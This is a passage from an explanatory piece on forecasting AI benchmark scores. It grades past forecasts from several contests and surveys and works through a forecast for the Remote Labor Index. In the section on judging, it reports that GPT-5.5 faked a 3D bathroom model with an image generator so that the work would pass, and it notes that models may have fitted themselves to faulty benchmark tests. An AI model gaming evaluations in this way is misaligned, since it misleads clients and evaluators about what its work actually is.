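| Simple agents, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% by February |
| Best agents reach 90% | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| Simple agents reach 90% | January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 |

The forecasts for the best agents were good. The January forecast was 6 points too high, less than the typical error in the back-test, and the agents reached 90% about a month later than predicted. The forecasts for simple agents were much too low. The January forecast was 23 points too low, and the predicted date for reaching 90% was at least 16 months too late.

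The most likely cause is reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that they had fitted nearly all their curves to models from before o1 and had not allowed for extra computation at run time. The newer models could reason at length without help from an elaborate agent, so the advantage of the best agents was only about 4 points, rather than the predicted 33.

Some of the difference may come from test conditions, because the simple agents on the later leaderboards differed from the one the researchers used. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI improved the agent's software and raised its token limit.

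The benchmark also had faults. OpenAI checked 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that solved every problem might have scored only about 84%. The forecasters had assumed a maximum of 100%, which could explain why 87% was too high. Later scores of 94% and 97% suggest that models had somehow learned what the faulty tests accepted, and not all of that improvement would help with real software.

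The researchers made similar forecasts for January 2026 on two other tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they predicted scores of 55% for simple agents and 66% for the best ones. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, they predicted a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert. They expected agents to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval of almost eight years reflects how little data they had, and it is too wide to help anyone plan for the next release.

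### When to predict from inputs

Predicting from compute works best when the developer has announced the size of the training run and is keeping its methods much the same. Suppose a successor is due in three months and will use ten times the compute of the current model. Epoch AI's average trend implies a capability gain of about 0.14 units over three months, while the extra compute alone implies 0.39. The time trend is too low here because it reflects compute growing at its usual pace. For the same reason, it may be too high if the developer has no new chips.

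The advantage disappears when compute is secret. If a forecaster's estimate of compute could be three times too high or too low, the predicted capability could be off by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 units. That is about four months of progress at the average rate, so for a successor due in four months, the error could be as large as the expected gain, and a time trend would probably do better.

A new stage of training causes a different kind of error. A forecast based on pretraining compute would have missed nearly all of o1's gain over GPT-4o. Longer reasoning at run time causes the same problem, as the forecasts for simple agents showed. A time trend would also have missed the start of such a change, but forecasters can begin to correct it as soon as the new models have scores. A scaling law needs experiments with the new method, and outsiders may have to wait for the developer to publish them.

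A forecast based on size would also have been wrong about Gato's successor, RoboCat. RoboCat was no larger than Gato, so a forecast from DeepMind's three curves would have shown no improvement, but it scored 28 percentage points higher on one of the stacking tests.

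## How earlier short-range forecasts turned out

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict AI benchmark scores a year or two ahead, then compared the predictions with the results. Most predictions were too low, but the size of the error varied a lot from year to year.

### The surprise on MATH

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ran a contest through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record at the time was 6.9%.

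| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Measured in logits, the MATH score rose nearly four times as much as the forecasters expected.

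Nearly all of that rise came from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Google published the result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Some of the error may have come from lack of effort, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and some from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. They gave AI only about a one in four chance of beating 50% by then.

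The contest's longer forecasts were also too low. Participants expected 52% on MATH by June 2025, but the record had reached 94.8% by that January, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

In July 2022, just after Minerva came out, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were much more accurate. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record reached 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus users made similar forecasts at the time. Hypermind's participants expected only about 72.5% on MMLU, and the result was again far outside their range.

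Even these results depended on the rules. The MATH question barred calculators and some kinds of training data. The paper that reported the 69.6% result also described a method that added about 10 points but broke the rule on data. If the rules had allowed that method, Steinhardt's forecast would have been too low instead of slightly too high.

Steinhardt also predicted what would cause the gains, which few forecasters do. He was right that MMLU scores would rise mainly because of larger general-purpose models. For MATH, he listed several possible improvements and expected only some to happen, but nearly all did. He also forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data.

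### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Its questions on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks were about 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

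| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four. Timing may explain part of their advantage on MATH. Minerva came out close to the deadline for the first round of forecasts, and Steinhardt suspects that more of the experts had heard about it in time. In that round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would exceed 55%.

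Across all 38 questions with known answers, including some on energy and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Such rules do well on rare events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned, but assuming no change would have forecast MATH very poorly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

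The same people expected too much progress in clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Their low forecasts for AI therefore didn't come from general pessimism about technology.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is the best recent test because it asked 421 people for both a forecast and an 80% interval about one year ahead. The participants were mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Half of the participants thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

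The table comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
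| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. In logits, the actual gain was about half the forecast gain on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4 times the forecast gain on OSWorld and 1.9 times on Cybench.

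Several forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench's hacking tasks, because such scores might bring more scrutiny. Many expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly to about 90%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held those scores down, but OpenAI's later audit suggested that faults affected about 16% of the benchmark. If so, an agent that simply solved the problems correctly could not reach 88%.

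The OSWorld result is less certain than it looks, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI also raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the share of forecast intervals that contained the result may have been calculated with the older figure.

On average, the 80% intervals contained the benchmark results 81% of the time, which is excellent calibration. But only about 40% of respondents gave usable intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. There were also only five results, so one more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the average noticeably.

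The survey's forecasts of real-world effects were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the 80% intervals included it. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure, but even from the correct one, the two- to threefold growth that many people assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion.

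However, participants overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to about 0.6%.

They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

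The AI Digest survey for 2026 covers much the same things. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Most of the questions can't be scored until the year is over.

### Forecasts for 2026 that have already failed

Some forecasts for the end of 2026 proved too low long before that date. Many of them come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a monthly survey of 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

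In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the panel. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above average, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

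Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update to FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so the 94% score comes from the corrected test. The correction can't explain why the forecasts were too low, because a score on the old version had already exceeded them.

The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on them by 2030, and this minority was more accurate.

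The panel's forecast of time horizons was probably too low as well. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would find by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

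Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches METR's original estimate, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimate for recent models had already fallen to about three and a half months with newer data. At METR's more cautious doubling time of 131 days, for all models since 2023, the horizon would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of December. These doubling times are for 50% horizons, but 80% horizons have grown at a broadly similar pace. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he considered his forecast on track.

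Forecasts about mathematical research missed by far more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution its AI had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

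Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025, he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, so he underestimated how much steady progress would raise low scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

### Predicting one model's result

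Forecasting one particular model's performance doesn't require predicting when the next advance will arrive. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that its 50% time horizon would be 2 hours and 49 minutes, 15 minutes short of twice o3's. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. The forecast was about 23% too high, a small error given that METR's 95% interval ran from 1 to 4.5 hours.

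Guesses about GPT-5's size are harder to check because OpenAI never published its size or training compute. After the release, one forum user argued from the model's price and speed that it was about as large as GPT-4.1 and had probably taken less compute to train than the biggest models. That guess is consistent with what Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that by early 2026 no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

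Claude Mythos Preview provided a more detailed test. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted the model's time horizon from its benchmark scores. Donahue combined the scores into a single number, much as the ECI does, and fitted a line relating that number to the logarithm of the time horizon for 14 earlier models. The line fitted very well (R² = 0.977) and predicted a time horizon for Mythos of about 16 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%.

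METR later estimated that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, the longest it can measure reliably. Donahue's forecast may therefore have been much too low, but it wasn't too high. The 80% result is a better test. It was 3.1 hours, only 15% above the prediction.

The choice of curve made a large difference. Other versions of Donahue's calculation gave 0.9 to 4.3 hours at 80% success and about 8 to 27 hours at 50%. He gave most weight to the straight line for recent models, which had the smallest errors when he predicted each model from the others.

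Single benchmarks predicted Mythos Preview's 50% horizon badly. The six he tried gave predictions of 5.4 to 18.1 hours, and four of these were below the 12 hours METR had already measured for Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest prediction came from GPQA Diamond, a nearly saturated set of hard science questions on which the best earlier model scored 92.4% and Mythos Preview scored 94.5%.

Mythos Preview also makes the LEAP forecast harder to defend. The model and Donahue's prediction of 2.7 hours had both been public knowledge for 13 days when the survey opened. A panellist who accepted that prediction and still forecast 3.4 hours for December was expecting very little improvement over the rest of the year. Many panellists had probably just started from the 1.5 hours given in the question.

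### How much AI would speed up research

Forecasters also apparently underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. thezvi writes that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to become only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either. According to METR's October estimates, Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, so AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

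Greenblatt explained his reasoning in *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026). He thought AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive but made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He thought the overall effect was smaller because engineering is only part of research work, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

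If algorithms account for 70% of progress, the middle of Greenblatt's range, and AI makes algorithmic progress 1.25 times as fast, then overall progress is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.25, or about 1.18 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.8 times as fast, algorithmic progress would have to be more than twice as fast.

The two figures use different baselines. Greenblatt compared progress with what it would be without AI tools, while METR compared it with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. METR also studied only Anthropic, where Greenblatt expected the largest effect. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would leave AI's contribution within Greenblatt's range. His forecast was probably too low, but METR's evidence is too uncertain to show by how much.

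Other estimates from mid-2026 were higher. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated a 2-times speed-up in coding, with a lower bound of about 1.04, and cited Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express reports that their average in October was 12, double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A forecaster who took the staff's figures as the speed-up in overall progress would have guessed far too high.

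### When forecasts were too high

Forecasters have also made plenty of overestimates of AI progress. The clearest examples come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI largely takes over its own development within about two years. One of its creators was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also forecast Gato's successor. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

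The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. A graph released with the scenario showed an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours by the end of 2025. METR's longest measurement at that point was just over one hour. Lifland and Kokotajlo say the graph contained an error and that actual progress closely matched a typical run of their model.

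*AI 2027* described the path its creators thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so an average pace below 100% of the scenario's isn't surprising. Not all of its forecasts were too high. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that agentic coding had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than the group expected. thezvi thinks METR's finding about Anthropic means the acceleration of research is several months ahead of the scenario.

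Famous predictions by individuals have often overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate ordinary forecasters are. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

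Several overestimates followed a sudden jump in scores. Before OpenAI announced o3, the AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low. After o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%, new forecasts were about 10% too high. In early 2025, the 14 traders in the prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 59% chance of a score of at least 50%. The best score turned out to be 40.7%.

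Forecasters also overestimated progress after Minerva. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the forecast for June 2023 ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was 69.6%. But forecasters don't always overreact to a jump. LEAP's panellists underestimated time horizons just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

A late forecast can also look more impressive than it was. The final median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, and the actual result was 86.4%. But OpenAI had already published that result for GPT-4 about three months before the deadline, so users mostly had to guess whether anyone would beat it in time.

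### How much to widen an interval

The contest, the tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP provide 16 benchmark forecasts whose direction of error is clear. This count includes Steinhardt's own for 2023 and excludes the unfinished question about time horizons. Thirteen forecasts were too low, and three were too high by modest amounts. The largest errors were all underestimates. For the nine forecasts with exact percentages and covering about a year, the median error was 10 percentage points.

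If forecast errors follow a bell curve, forecasters whose 90% intervals contain only half the results need intervals about 2.4 times as wide. This is because 90% of outcomes lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the forecast and 50% lie within 0.67, and 1.64/0.67 is about 2.4.

| Forecasts | Stated interval | Share containing the result | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, four benchmarks for 2022 | 90% | 50% | 2.4 times |
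| AI Digest, five benchmarks for 2025 | 80% | 81% | None |
| AI Digest, public concern for 2025 | 80% | 73% | 1.2 times |
| AI Digest, company revenue for 2025 | 80% | 58% | 1.6 times |

The 2.4 figure comes from only four questions, but it is unlikely to be pure chance. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the true answer should fall outside two or more of four 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. The difference between 2022 and 2025 probably has more to do with events than with skill. Minerva came out after the forecasts for 2022 were made, whereas many of the forecasters for 2025 had already seen what o3 could do.

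Nobody knows in advance which kind of year is coming, so it makes sense to average the two. Over the nine benchmark questions, the average widening is about 1.6 times. A forecaster whose first 80% interval for next year's score is 50% to 70% should therefore widen it from 20 points to about 32. Most past errors were underestimates, so most of the extra width belongs at the top, giving a range of perhaps 47% to 79%.

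## A worked forecast, from base rate to probability

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026. A forecaster can use the methods described so far to estimate what the best released agent will score four months later, on March 9, 2027.

### The index and its record

The test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that human professionals, mostly freelancers on the job platform Upwork, had already completed. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

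An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

AI judges are faster than human judges, but their scores are much too high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from people. On one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake the picture of it, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

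The table combines scores listed in July on Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with later scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent | Released | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | By October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.75% | −3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | −3.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.25% | −2.71 |
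| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.33% | −2.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 17.9% | −1.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 20.8% | −1.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 21.3% | −1.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

By early December, 41.3% was still the record. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, but thezvi's list of launch benchmarks in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* doesn't include the Remote Labor Index.

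A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work, because the projects exclude anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met its standard for an employee.

METR's time horizons are little help with this forecast because the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, yet they can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. So the base rate has to come from the index's own record.

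### Writing the question

Manifold already has a prediction market on the best score by the end of 2026, *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*. It accepts only official results, a sensible rule to copy. It also switches to any new version of the index, which is less suitable here because a harder set of projects would break the trend.

A suitable question is "What is the highest automation rate on the original 240 projects, as published by Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety on April 9, 2027, for an agent that any paying customer could use by March 9?" The month between the two dates leaves time for people to grade the work. The question needs a fixed date for reading the score because published scores can change. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5, but the leaderboard later showed 15.8%.

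### A first estimate

The simplest trend uses only the first and last scores:

- Gain in logits: −0.35 − (−3.66) = 3.31
- Gain per month: 3.31/13 = 0.25
- Expected logit after four more months: −0.35 + 4 × 0.255 = 0.67
- Expected score: 1/(1 + e^(−0.67)) = 66%

With an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 logits, a first 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, from 0.03 to 1.31 logits, or from 51% to 79%.

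The starting score of 2.5% represents only six successful projects. This small count hardly affects the forecast, which would have been 69% with four successes or 64% with eight.

Changes in the test could matter more. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It had also added a second agent that criticises the work until the first agent has fixed it or the budget runs out. Some of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% must come from this help. But from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 the score rose by 0.26 logits a month, nearly the same rate as over the whole period.

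A linear trend gives a lower forecast. The score rose by 38.8 percentage points in 13 months, or about 3 a month, which implies 53% in March. The Center for AI Safety has said that the score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. That rate fits the past year fairly well, but four more months of it would bring the score to an impossible 104%.

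Back-tests don't clearly favour logits over percentage points. As of June, the trend in logits since October 2025 implied 28% for September and 39% for November, while the trend in points implied 21% and 24%. The actual scores were 21.3% and 41.3%, so each method was nearly right once and clearly wrong once. The better argument for logits is still that they account for the limits at 0% and 100%.

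### Widening the interval

A standard deviation of 0.5 is probably too small. In February 2026, a forecaster extending the trend by four months would have predicted 7% for June, but Fable 5 scored 15.8%, which is 0.9 logits higher. The change of set-up explains part of that miss, but the set-up could change again. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports how much the set-up can change a single model's score on a puzzle test.

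Past one-year benchmark forecasts needed intervals about 1.6 times as wide, so the standard deviation here rises to 0.8 and the 80% interval becomes 41% to 84%.

This wider curve gives a 10% chance of a score below 41.3%, but a record score can't go down. That 10% can be treated as the chance that nobody beats Fable 5.2 in time, whether because no strong model comes out, the new ones do worse, or the graders are late.

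Past records suggest about the same figure. At least eight agents in the table set a new record, and none of the earlier records lasted four months. The small-sample correction used earlier gives (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. Adding this to the 10% already in the curve would count the same risk twice.

The timing of releases also suggests that a long wait is unlikely. Fable 5 came out on June 9, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to Kryukov and Petrov's *Agents on Rails* (2026). The gaps between Fable releases were about 12 and 10 weeks, so a third gap of similar length would end between mid-January and early February.

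Faulty projects could keep even a perfect agent well below 100%. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* rates the test "Not enough info". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reached verdicts on four other benchmarks that October and found three of them flawed. Judging may also get harder. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time when nearly all the AI work was plainly bad, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex.

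If a tenth of the projects are impossible to pass, the forecaster can divide each score by 0.9 before converting it to logits, and multiply the forecast by 0.9 at the end. This lowers the median from 66% to 64% and the top of the interval from 84% to 78%.

The last adjustment allows for the possibility that Fable 5.2 was unusually good. A line fitted to all ten scores in the table rises by 0.23 logits a month and passes through 31% in November, well below Fable 5.2's score. It reaches 53% in March, which matches the straight line in percentage points only by coincidence. Fable 5 was also above the fitted line, and over the next three months the record rose only half as fast as usual. But one case is weak evidence that the same will happen again, and later models will probably build on whatever made Fable 5.2 better. A median of 60% is a reasonable compromise between 53% and 64%.

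Keeping the ends of the interval in place and moving the middle to 60% gives this forecast:

| Score in March 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Still 41.3% | 10% |
| Above 41.3% but below 50% | 15% |
| 50% to 60% | 25% |
| 60% to 70% | 25% |
| 70% to 78% | 15% |
| Above 78% | 10% |

The 25% on the top rows is justified because forecasters have already underestimated this index. In early 2026, traders on Manifold gave about a one in three chance that the best score would reach 40% by the end of the year, and it reached that level seven weeks before the year ended.

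### Forecasting the cause

A question about methods can use the strict definition from the earlier count of releases: "Will the developer of the new record-holder announce that it used a kind of training that no released model had used before Fable 5.2?" If nobody sets a new record, the question is void.

New kinds of training appeared at a corrected rate of 33% a year, which is about 13% over four months (1 − 0.67^(1/3)). At an estimated 7% per record-setting release, two such releases would give 14%. A forecast of 15% is close to both.

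The definition has to exclude changes that sound new but aren't a new kind of training. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's first "lightly looped" model, which roughly means that it passes information through some of the same layers more than once. That is a change of architecture, so it wouldn't count. The article also calls Astra the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. If both descriptions are right, new hardware and a new design arrived together, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

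The earlier estimates imply that about 40% of the gain will come from scale, with a range from 20% to 55%. The chance that scale supplies at least half is perhaps 25%. We may never be able to score this forecast, though. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 gives its price and its results on 14 tests, but not its training compute or training method.

The missing compute figure could greatly change the answer. At a sixfold gain per year, efficiency improves about 1.8-fold in four months. If the next model uses the same training compute as Fable 5.2, scale contributes nothing. If it uses three times as much, the share formula gives scale ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 1.8), or 65%. Published compute figures wouldn't fully separate scale from new methods, because the gain from a new method can depend on scale. Some of the gain on this index may also come from a bigger budget per project or a better critic, which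 are neither training compute nor training methods.

A forecaster can still publish the 40% as an opinion but needs a different question for scoring, such as whether the developer will publish the new model's total training compute by April 9. In the earlier table of twelve release pairs, no developer published this figure for the newer model, so the corrected base rate is 1/14, or 7%.

### Updating on news

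Two hypothetical examples show how news should change these probabilities. In the first, a developer announces in January that its next flagship model will cost five times as much per token as Fable 5.2. In the second, an employee leaks documents describing a new training method.

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the news if the answer is yes divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is no. For the leak and the question about a new method:

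- Odds before the leak: 0.15/0.85 = 0.18
- Likelihood ratio: 30%/5% = 6
- Odds after the leak: 0.18 × 6 = 1.06
- Probability after the leak: 1.06/(1 + 1.06) = 51%

The chances of seeing each piece of news are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

| News | Question | Before | Chance of news if yes | Chance of news if no | Ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Score of at least 60%? | 50% | 9% | 6% | 1.5 | 60% |
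| Price rise | At least half the gain from scale? | 25% | 15% | 5% | 3 | 50% |
| Leak | Score of at least 60%? | 50% | 10.5% | 7% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Leak | New kind of training announced? | 15% | 30% | 5% | 6 | 51% |

A higher price suggests a larger model, and sometimes a better one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and its score on the index was nearly twice as high. But Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 and scored more than twice as high. A price rise could also hurt the score, because unless the graders raised their $150 budget, it would buy only a fifth as many tokens. The ratio for the score is therefore only 1.5.

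The leak is strong evidence that the method exists but weaker evidence about the forecast, because the developer might not finish the model by March, might keep the method secret after releasing the model, or might find that the method helps with mathematics but not with floor plans.

If both pieces of news arrived, multiplying the two ratios would raise the probability of a score of 60% or more to 69%. Multiplying is right only if each piece adds independent evidence. If the leaked method is what makes the new model expensive, the evidence overlaps, and the probability should be between 60% and 69%.

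### Scoring the result

The distribution can be scored as forecasts about three thresholds. For two possible results, the table compares it with the first estimate, which had a median of 66% and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The last two rows show the average Brier score, where lower is better.

| | Final forecast | First estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 50% | 75% | 91% |
| Chance of at least 60% | 50% | 70% |
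| Chance of at least 70% | 25% | 36% |
| Average Brier score if the result is 68% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Average Brier score if the result is 45% | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The adjustments will have made the forecast slightly worse if the trend continues and the best agent scores 68%, but much better if progress slows and the best score is 45%. If these were the only two possible results, the first estimate would be the better choice only if 68% were about four times as likely as 45%.

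The 15% forecast for a new kind of training would score 0.02 if the developer announces none and 0.72 if it does.

### A checklist of errors

- A stale benchmark: several developers' best models bunch together near the top of the test while still differing on other tests, or most of the remaining failures turn out to be faulty questions. The Remote Labor Index isn't there yet, but it could be by late 2027.
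- Double-counting compute and time: the forecaster adds a gain for a larger training run to a time trend that already includes the usual growth in compute. The same method, applied to last year, then predicts more progress than there was. Only compute beyond the usual growth should be added.
- Anchoring on the last release: the forecast changes a lot when the newest model is left out. Without Fable 5.2, the two-point trend gives about 49% for March instead of 66%. Repeating the jump from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 every two months would give 83%.
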